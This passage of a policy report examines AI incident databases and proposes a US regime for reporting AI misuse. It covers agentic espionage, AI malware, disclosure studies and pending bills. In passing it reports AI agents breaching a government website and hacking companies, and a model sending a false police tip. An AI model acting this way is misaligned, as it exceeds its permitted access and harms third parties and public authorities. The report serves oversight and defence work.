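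Journalists also prefer some cases to others. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that databases built on news favour events that are novel or emotive, tell a human story or cause measurable harm such as a death. The paper is about AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, but its argument applies equally well to misuse. The first espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent made headlines around the world, but the fiftieth might be covered only briefly in a security newsletter. Mengesha and colleagues add that the databases over-represent English-speaking victims with the resources to make themselves heard.

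They still think the databases can provide a reasonable minimum count for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. This is probably right for a carefully checked list of incidents. The OECD's headline total can't serve as a minimum, because it includes duplicates and thousands of hazards.

### How the databases describe six known cases

The six cases below show how the databases date and describe misuse. Four come from Anthropic's reports, while LAMEHUG comes from CERT-UA and PromptLock from ESET. They can't show what share of misuse the databases capture, because each already had a known entry in at least one of them. To test coverage properly, a researcher would take ten cases from labs' threat reports, search for each in two databases and record which were missing.

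| Case | Entry | Description | Delay after the first public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code, North Korean job fraud and ransomware sales (three cases) | AI Incident Database, 1201 | Misuse that Anthropic reportedly identified | At most 65 days |
| LAMEHUG | AI Incident Database, 1220 | Malware in a "purported" APT28-linked attack | 15 to 106 days |
| GTG-1002 | AI Incident Database, 1263 | Autonomous cyber espionage by a state-linked group | At most 79 days |
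| GTG-1002, again | OECD monitor | Incident: autonomous cyberattacks by state-sponsored hackers | Entry dated the same day |
| PromptLock | OECD monitor | Hazard: a university's ransomware prototype | At least a week |

The delays for the AI Incident Database are ranges because they are based on the periods in which its editors added each batch of incidents. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covers incidents 1153 to 1253, and the one for November 2025 to January 2026 covers 1254 to 1361. GTG-1002 was the tenth of 108 incidents in the second batch, so the editors probably added it within weeks. Even a short delay makes the database useless for warning a hospital during an attack, which is not its purpose.

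How a database defines an incident matters more than its speed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* combines three unrelated kinds of crime because Anthropic described them in the same report. One of them, an extortion campaign, hit at least 17 organisations. The entry could therefore count as one publication, three cases or at least 17 victims.

The incident dates can also distort a chart. Incident 1201, the extortion campaign that Anthropic (2025) called "vibe hacking", has the date of Anthropic's report, 27 August 2025. Anthropic later wrote that it had identified this activity in June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* dates GTG-1002 to 13 November, but according to an editor's note, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. A quarterly chart of attacks based on these dates would put both cases one quarter too late.

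Automatic labels can also distort counts. The AI Incident Database displays machine-generated categories from MIT's list of AI risks. Incident 1201 is under cyberattacks and weapons, but GTG-1002 is under "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". That label has some basis, since espionage is a form of surveillance, but anyone counting cyberattacks by category would miss one of the best-known examples.

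The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) includes three articles about how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude, which came out on the same day as the espionage report. The software correctly classified these articles as describing no harm but left them in the entry. In its explanation of another article, it also gave the number of organisations the hackers had infiltrated as about 30, which was the number they had targeted.

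The wording of an article can change how the OECD's software classifies an event. The OECD entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* correctly classifies PromptLock, the New York University prototype, as a hazard, because nobody had used it in an attack. But the software labelled two of the entry's five articles as incidents. One was headlined "First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered", and the software recorded that the program was already harming people by locking their data.

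The monitor isn't consistent about such cases. The OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026) is about flaws that researchers found and Anthropic fixed. Its summary describes only what attackers could have done, yet the automated explanation is that the flaws "directly led to realized harms". The monitor also counts the Taiwanese romance scam as an incident, even though bank staff and the police stopped the victim from losing any money.

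The entry for LAMEHUG preserves much more useful information because it includes the text of Cato Networks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025). That text contains the file fingerprints, the server addresses and the confidence level of the attribution, which the database doesn't record in separate fields.

### Comparing incidents with companies' disclosures

Researchers can also use the databases to check what companies tell investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. American law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to disclose risks that matter to investors.

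Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, then removed duplicates and events that caused no harm. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the monitor. The monitor had held 14,530 entries months earlier, so well under half of its entries counted as separate incidents missing from the other two databases.

The researchers then sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk and looked for the same types in 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after.

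| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They never disclosed the risk in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because scam losses usually fall on the victims rather than the company. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

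If a company has warned investors in general terms that criminals might misuse its AI, the study counts every such incident as disclosed, even if the company never mentions one. The true level of disclosure is therefore lower than the study's figures suggest. The databases it uses are also biased towards large, English-speaking companies, and five companies account for 76% of the incidents. AI models did most of the classification, although the main model's results closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 incidents.

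The study leaves out companies not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which is its most serious limit for misuse. It supports the conclusion that filings for investors are a poor place to look for individual incidents, but it can't show how openly those two labs report misuse.

### Which questions the databases can answer

The databases are good for learning what kinds of harm have occurred and finding examples to study. A hospital rehearsing its response to an AI-assisted attack could start with the AI Incident Database's entry on GTG-1002, which collects 34 reports, including Anthropic's account and articles that doubt it. The entry is less useful for working out why the attack succeeded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public databases usually lack the sensitive evidence, such as an agent's reasoning, that investigators need to establish causes.

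Trends are much harder to measure from these databases. The number of entries depends on how many people use AI, how often that use causes harm and how much of the harm gets reported. If journalists covered 20 of every 100 attacks instead of 10, the count would double though the number of attacks had not changed.

In an example that doesn't involve misuse, Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them from doing so. They also estimated the true numbers from surveys, web traffic and figures OpenAI had published.

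| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| The same, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated harmful share of conversations about self-harm | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

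The researchers estimate that total harm rose but that each conversation about self-harm became less likely to go badly. A reader who saw only the raw counts would instead conclude that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. The estimate is rough because it assumes that OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots, but it separates growing use from growing danger.

Mengesha and colleagues could not make even a rough estimate for hacking. They searched for AI-enabled attacks that caused data breaches at large financial firms, comparing the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. Matches rose from one to two in the AI Incident Database and from three to four in the OECD's monitor. Attackers don't announce how many firms they target, failed attacks go unreported, and no available source separated financial breaches by how much AI the attackers had used. The researchers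 rightly classified the trend as unknown, because a single extra news story could double such a small count.

The databases can't provide success rates either. In the Agent Incident Registry, 38% of records involve real harm, but this isn't the share of attacks that succeed, because the registry also includes researchers' demonstrations and disclosed flaws. Harm occurred in 92 of the 110 records of real attacks or attempts, but in only 5 of the 285 records of demonstrations and flaws. If researchers published more demonstrations, the overall share would fall even if criminals did just as much damage. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the 38% figure as a failure rate.

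The databases are also unreliable for comparing labs. TIME notes that incident reports name the major AI companies most often, which is unsurprising given how many people use their products. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent, but didn't adjust for the number of users. Anthropic's threat reports supplied four of the six cases above. If Anthropic had published nothing, it would probably have fewer entries in these databases and look safer.

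## Designing a reporting regime that would work

Public databases depend on what journalists notice, while the best evidence of misuse stays with labs, victims and security vendors. Reformers have proposed many ways to get that evidence to people who can use it. Most of the proposals deal with AI systems that malfunction or escape, so they need to be adapted for cases in which a person is trying to do harm.

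### Purpose, and the example of aviation

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries and describes each by seven choices: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The goal affects most of the other choices. A system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few systems do both, because a company that expects a fine is reluctant to volunteer information.

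Reports of misuse can also warn people who still have time to avoid harm. In the hospital's case, warning them matters more than learning or punishment, because a warning loses most of its value within days, while officials can study the lab's safeguards months later.

The usual model for a learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who makes or sees a mistake sends a report to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details and regularly sends out feedback on hazards. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with information that no other source had.

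Copying these rules doesn't guarantee the same result. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar difficulty with AI developers, who compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

Misuse also involves an adversary. A hacker can read a safety bulletin and learn how to avoid detection, which isn't a problem with bad weather or tired pilots. NASA can remove the names from a pilot's report and keep the lesson, but a report on the hospital's attacker is of little use to the hospital without the server addresses. Pilots report their own mistakes in return for leniency, but a criminal won't. The lab therefore has to report a customer, and doing so may reveal failures in the lab's own safeguards.

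Two features of the aviation system still suit the reporting of AI misuse. The office that receives reports doesn't punish the people who send them, and it tells them what it has learned.

### Who should report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recommends combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from others, and reports from the public, including journalists. Dixon and Frase argue that each is inadequate alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

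Compulsory reporting can work. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But reports from other people add incidents and details. Most reports of wildlife hitting commercial aircraft reach the regulator through one system. Air traffic staff supply another 7%, and add information to a further 7% that others have already reported. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

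The duty to report misuse should fall on labs and on companies that run other developers' models for customers, because they have the account records. Victims need a separate duty to report, which CIRCIA would create for many of them. Leiserson testified to Congress for the Institute for Security and Technology on 2 December (*Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026). He warned that without CIRCIA, private companies' incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way" instead of reaching the government (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

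Security vendors should be free to report but not obliged to. A hospital might hesitate to call a vendor that had to tell the government everything it found.

### What should trigger a report

A law can define what must be reported by listing events, setting a minimum amount of harm or requiring a judgement about risk. Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research proposes another approach in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a model, a lab would have to write a "national security case" arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat. It would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

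A lab might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit flaws in real systems. If the hospital's attacker turned out to be such a person, the lab would have to report the case even if the defences held. The trigger catches near misses and adapts to each model. But labs write their own claims, so a lab that claims less may have less to report. Ortega's trigger could also miss attacks by experts. GTG-1002 was a suspected state group, so its success wouldn't weaken a claim about people with no security training.

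Arnold and Llerena would base the trigger on what officials could learn. They suggest reports on unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. This would have covered GTG-1002 in 2025. It might not cover the fiftieth campaign of the same kind, because officials would learn very little from it, even though its victims would need a warning just as much.

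Few proposals explicitly mention misuse. One that does comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which gives as examples the detected use of AI in disinformation campaigns and in the development of biological weapons.

Companies can more easily avoid reporting if the rule is vague about what triggers a report. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws. Companies then didn't report these thefts even when the criminals had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The trigger for reporting AI misuse should therefore be something a lab can observe, such as a customer's agent running commands in a stranger's network, rather than a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

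The trigger must also keep the number of reports manageable. GovAI wants near misses to be reportable, and they are often the best source of lessons. But by one estimate, near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as incidents that cause harm. A lab that reported every refused request for malware would make it hard to find the cases that need a quick response.

A reasonable compromise is to require a report when a lab has good reason to believe that someone used its model to operate inside another organisation's systems without permission, or to work on a weapon that could kill many people. In one year, Anthropic's analysts found 54 accounts, about one a week, that had used Claude to move through a network they had already entered. The true number is probably higher, but a government office could handle several times as many.

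This trigger excludes most fraud and propaganda, because labs would often have no victim to name in an urgent notice. Labs could report totals for these cases and voluntarily report the serious ones individually.

### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would create a national duty to report. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report safety incidents. A Commerce Department official would evaluate the reports, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. PolicyRisk lists stolen model weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk among the incidents the bill covers. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do.

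The attack on the hospital would probably fall outside this definition. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, so California could not make up for a narrow federal definition by widening its own.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is more flexible. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would set the exact thresholds after consulting developers, and pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It could also choose whether to include misuse.

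In November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require labs to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations, and to set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September.

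None of these seems close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

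The White House may move faster. Its AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force is also looking at jailbreaks, so its process could cover some misuse. But Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly requires companies to report even break-ins by their own agents.

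### Who receives the report, and how soon

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends a voluntary reporting hub at NIST. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST because it works closely with companies but doesn't regulate them. They doubted that CISA had the expertise to deal with chemical and biological weapons or with discrimination by algorithms.

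For misuse, CISA is still the better choice. It already receives reports from victims, and an office can tell that a lab and a hospital are reporting the same attack only if it receives both reports. CISA could forward weapons cases to specialists. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for pollution and railway accidents, taking the first report and passing it to the right agency. But CISA would need to replace some of the staff it has lost.

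Labs also need to know exactly whom to contact. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached an Australian government website that hosts Medicare statistics, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Many cases cross borders, so the office would have to pass warnings to its counterparts abroad, as national CERTs already do. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act also allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, so that countries and companies could share lessons from serious cases, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes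 international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

Ortega would give labs at most 24 hours to notify the government, compared with seven days in Moran's bill. Wei and Heim suggest that severe incidents may call for an early report that the company can amend later. A brief notice within three days and a full account within 60 would fit that approach.

A reporting deadline that starts when an AI lab detects an incident doesn't make the lab detect it sooner. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before any such deadline would have started.

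### What the report contains, and the example of CVE

Croxton and colleagues want a form that accepts a lot of detail but requires very little. It would also record whether someone misused the AI deliberately. In its first notice, a lab could list the affected organisations, the attacker's server addresses, the relevant dates and its confidence in each. It could leave out the customer's name, which the police can seek through the courts, and the prompts, as long as it was required to preserve them. GovAI recommends that governments specify what data labs must keep.

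Each case also needs one number that everyone can use. The CVE catalogue already does this for software flaws. An authorised organisation, often the company that makes the software, assigns each flaw a number, sometimes before the details are public. Two vendors can then give the flaw different nicknames without causing much confusion. MITRE runs the catalogue with funding from CISA. CVE provides no analysis, so NIST's experts analyse the entries in a separate database.

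Both parts have had problems. NIST cut back its analysis in February 2024, leaving thousands of flaws without severity scores. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's contract to run the catalogue only about a day before it was due to expire. A numbering system for misuse should therefore have more than one source of funding, and its numbers should be useful even when nobody has time to analyse the cases.

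The CVE model also depends on each numbered item staying the same. A software flaw stays in its product until someone fixes it, but an attacker can change servers, tools and targets in a day. Officials would therefore need to be able to merge cases, split them or mark two as overlapping, as with Anthropic's GTG-20006 and Microsoft's Storm-2945.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because they can install a fix. With AI misuse there may be nothing to install, and an attacker who recognises their own case in a published entry learns that someone has noticed. Each case number should therefore stay confidential until the public account of that case appears.

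### Legal protection and investigation

Hoefer explains why labs may hold back. A candid report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information could help prevent another incident, but it could also help someone sue or prosecute the company.

Legal protection can make companies more open. According to CNAS (2026), the liability and antitrust protections in the 2015 information sharing law gave companies the confidence to share intelligence they would previously have withheld. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour to protect companies that report early and candidly. Pilots make sense because nobody knows how much protection labs would need.

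Full immunity would be too generous. A lab that carelessly helped someone attack a hospital shouldn't escape a lawsuit by reporting the misuse. A better rule would stop regulators and the hospital's lawyers from using the report itself as evidence, but let them use whatever they found elsewhere. The same law should protect labs that make honest mistakes when reporting, and require them to correct a notice about an innocent customer.

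Someone also has to check the reports in the most serious cases. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents. The closest American example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate. Wei and Heim write that companies are more willing to take part in its investigations partly because they get access to information.

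Ortega goes further and proposes an agency that could examine the model and the lab's documents, and then require all relevant labs to improve their security. Labs would probably write much more guarded notices if the office receiving them could also order expensive changes, so it would be better to give that power to a separate regulator.

The EU's AI Office both receives disclosures and investigates the labs that make them. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face breach, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation may produce better information about that breach, but it may also lead other labs to consult their lawyers before reporting anything.

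### Getting warnings to defenders and the public

Arnold and Llerena argue that holding information in a state office with little authority has most of the drawbacks of reporting and few of the benefits. The receiving office should have its own deadline, such as one day to warn any organisation a lab has named. Some railway companies left their reporting scheme because they saw no results, so the office should also tell the lab what came of its report.

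Croxton and colleagues would give reporting organisations earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. This could attract labs and vendors, but a small hospital with nothing to contribute would get the data later or get less of it. Warnings should go to everyone at risk, with only the deeper analysis reserved for contributors. According to White, Leiserson likewise told Congress that the government "needs to stand in" for organisations without the resources to respond to attacks.

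Leaving publication to labs produces uneven results. Fischer and Presta note that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A public account should include server addresses and techniques, which the attacker already knows, but leave out working prompts and how the lab caught the attacker.

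The table combines these choices into a minimal regime for the United States.

| Choice | Rule | Main precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn people at risk, then learn | Aviation, for keeping punishment separate |
| Who reports | Labs and companies that run models must, victims must under CIRCIA, others may | Dixon and Frase |
| Trigger | Use of a model inside someone else's systems without permission, or for work on a mass-casualty weapon | Narrower than Arnold and Llerena propose |
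| Recipient | CISA, which forwards reports to specialists and foreign CERTs | National Response Center |
| Deadline | Brief notice in 3 days, full account in 60 | Wei and Heim, for reporting in stages |
| Content | Targets, indicators, dates, confidence and a shared case number | CVE, Croxton and colleagues |
| Legal protection | Nobody can use the report as evidence against the reporter | GovAI's safe harbour pilots |
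| Investigation | Independent, for a few serious cases a year | Dixon and Frase, GovAI |
| Feedback | Warning to named targets within a day, and results to the lab | Aviation |
| Publication | An account of each case within 60 days, with quarterly totals | None |

### Testing the regime on four cases

Google says it saw the LAMEHUG malware weeks before Ukraine's CERT-UA did. As a security vendor, Google would have had no duty to report the malware, but a protected channel would have made it easier to give an early warning, if Google didn't already give one privately. Hugging Face, which the malware used to reach a language model, would have had to report once CERT-UA's advisory gave it good reason to suspect misuse. Hugging Face's records might have shown when the requests began and whether they came from other victims. A shared number would have linked LAMEHUG with Google's name for it,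 PROMPTSTEAL, from the start. The regime would not have made CERT-UA's own advisory come sooner or the link to Russia's APT28 more certain.

Under this regime, Anthropic's first notice about GTG-1002 would have given CISA the attackers' server addresses. CISA could have compared them with reports from victims and warned organisations that had no agreement with Anthropic. The public account would have included indicators of compromise, which would have answered the most practical criticism of Anthropic's report, that it contained none. An investigator with the logs could also have explained what was measured to support the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. But the attackers had probably broken into some of their targets before Anthropic noticed, and no reporting rule would have prevented that. The evidence for Chinese involvement might also have stayed secret.

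PromptLock was a university prototype with no victims, so nobody would have had to report it. ESET could have requested a number for it voluntarily, and the record would have been marked "no known attack". After the researchers came forward, CISA could have added that the program was theirs. Google could have found that note before listing PromptLock among AI malware two months later. The regime would have done very little to prevent the headlines, because ESET could still have announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware whenever it chose.

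Suppose the hospital's attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer. No lab would have an account to ban or prompts to preserve. CISA would have only the hospital's report, which might not mention AI, and whatever a vendor added voluntarily. If the vendor recognised an attack framework such as Artex, CISA could connect the case to others. The model's developer might learn that its safeguards had failed, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself and adapts as it goes.

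Open-weight models also make the regime's statistics harder to interpret. If attackers switched to running these models privately to avoid being reported, labs would send fewer notices even while attacks increased.

### Objections

Companies that already have to file many reports worry about the burden. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents American electricity companies, told Congress that one member expected to file about 65,000 reports by 2033 under CISA's draft of the CIRCIA rule (EEI (2025) repeats the figure). CISA had estimated a little over 200,000 reports from everyone. One company would account for nearly a third of that total, so at least one of the estimates is probably badly wrong. The dispute is a good argument for a narrow trigger. If each of the six big American labs in the Frontier Model Forum reported as many cases as Anthropic's 54, they would send about 320 notices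 a year. Croxton and colleagues estimate that their broader hub would cost the government $10 million to $25 million a year.

The electricity companies also object to overlap, since the federal government already had 45 cyber reporting requirements. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison said he wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work", according to Johnson. Laws against hacking and fraud can punish the hospital's attacker, but they don't require the lab to warn the hospital. The 45 requirements do burden victims, and Congress could reduce that burden by letting one report to CISA satisfy several of them. A lab's notice wouldn't duplicate the hospital's report, because the two contain different evidence.

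Burlison also doubts the value of a rule that takes two or three years to write when AI changes so quickly. CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, supports his point because victims still don't have to report incidents under it. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the reporting rules without a new law. That would make later changes easier, but it wouldn't speed up the first rule.

Reporting duties may also discourage labs from looking for misuse, which is a harder problem. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a law that requires companies to report only what they find in their risk assessments, but sets no minimum standard for those assessments. A company could then avoid reporting by assessing less. They recommend minimum standards, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. CISA could also compare reports from victims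 and vendors with those from labs. If vendors kept finding attacks that used one lab's model and the lab never reported any, investigators could start with that lab. This check would fail for attacks that leave no trace of the model, so some labs could still get away with not looking.

The objection most specific to misuse reporting is that the reports could leak. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about security flaws, and perhaps about misuse, carries risks that sharing safety lessons doesn't. Arnold and Llerena, who favour more disclosure, accept that some details could be dangerous or reveal trade secrets. A government database of unpublished attacks would attract spies and criminals. The regime reduces the risk by leaving prompts with the lab and sending CISA only what it needs to warn victims. A hacker who broke into CISA could still learn which organisations were under attack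 and which attackers the labs had spotted. CISA could limit the damage by deleting victims' names once it had warned them, but it would have to keep some addresses to match later reports.
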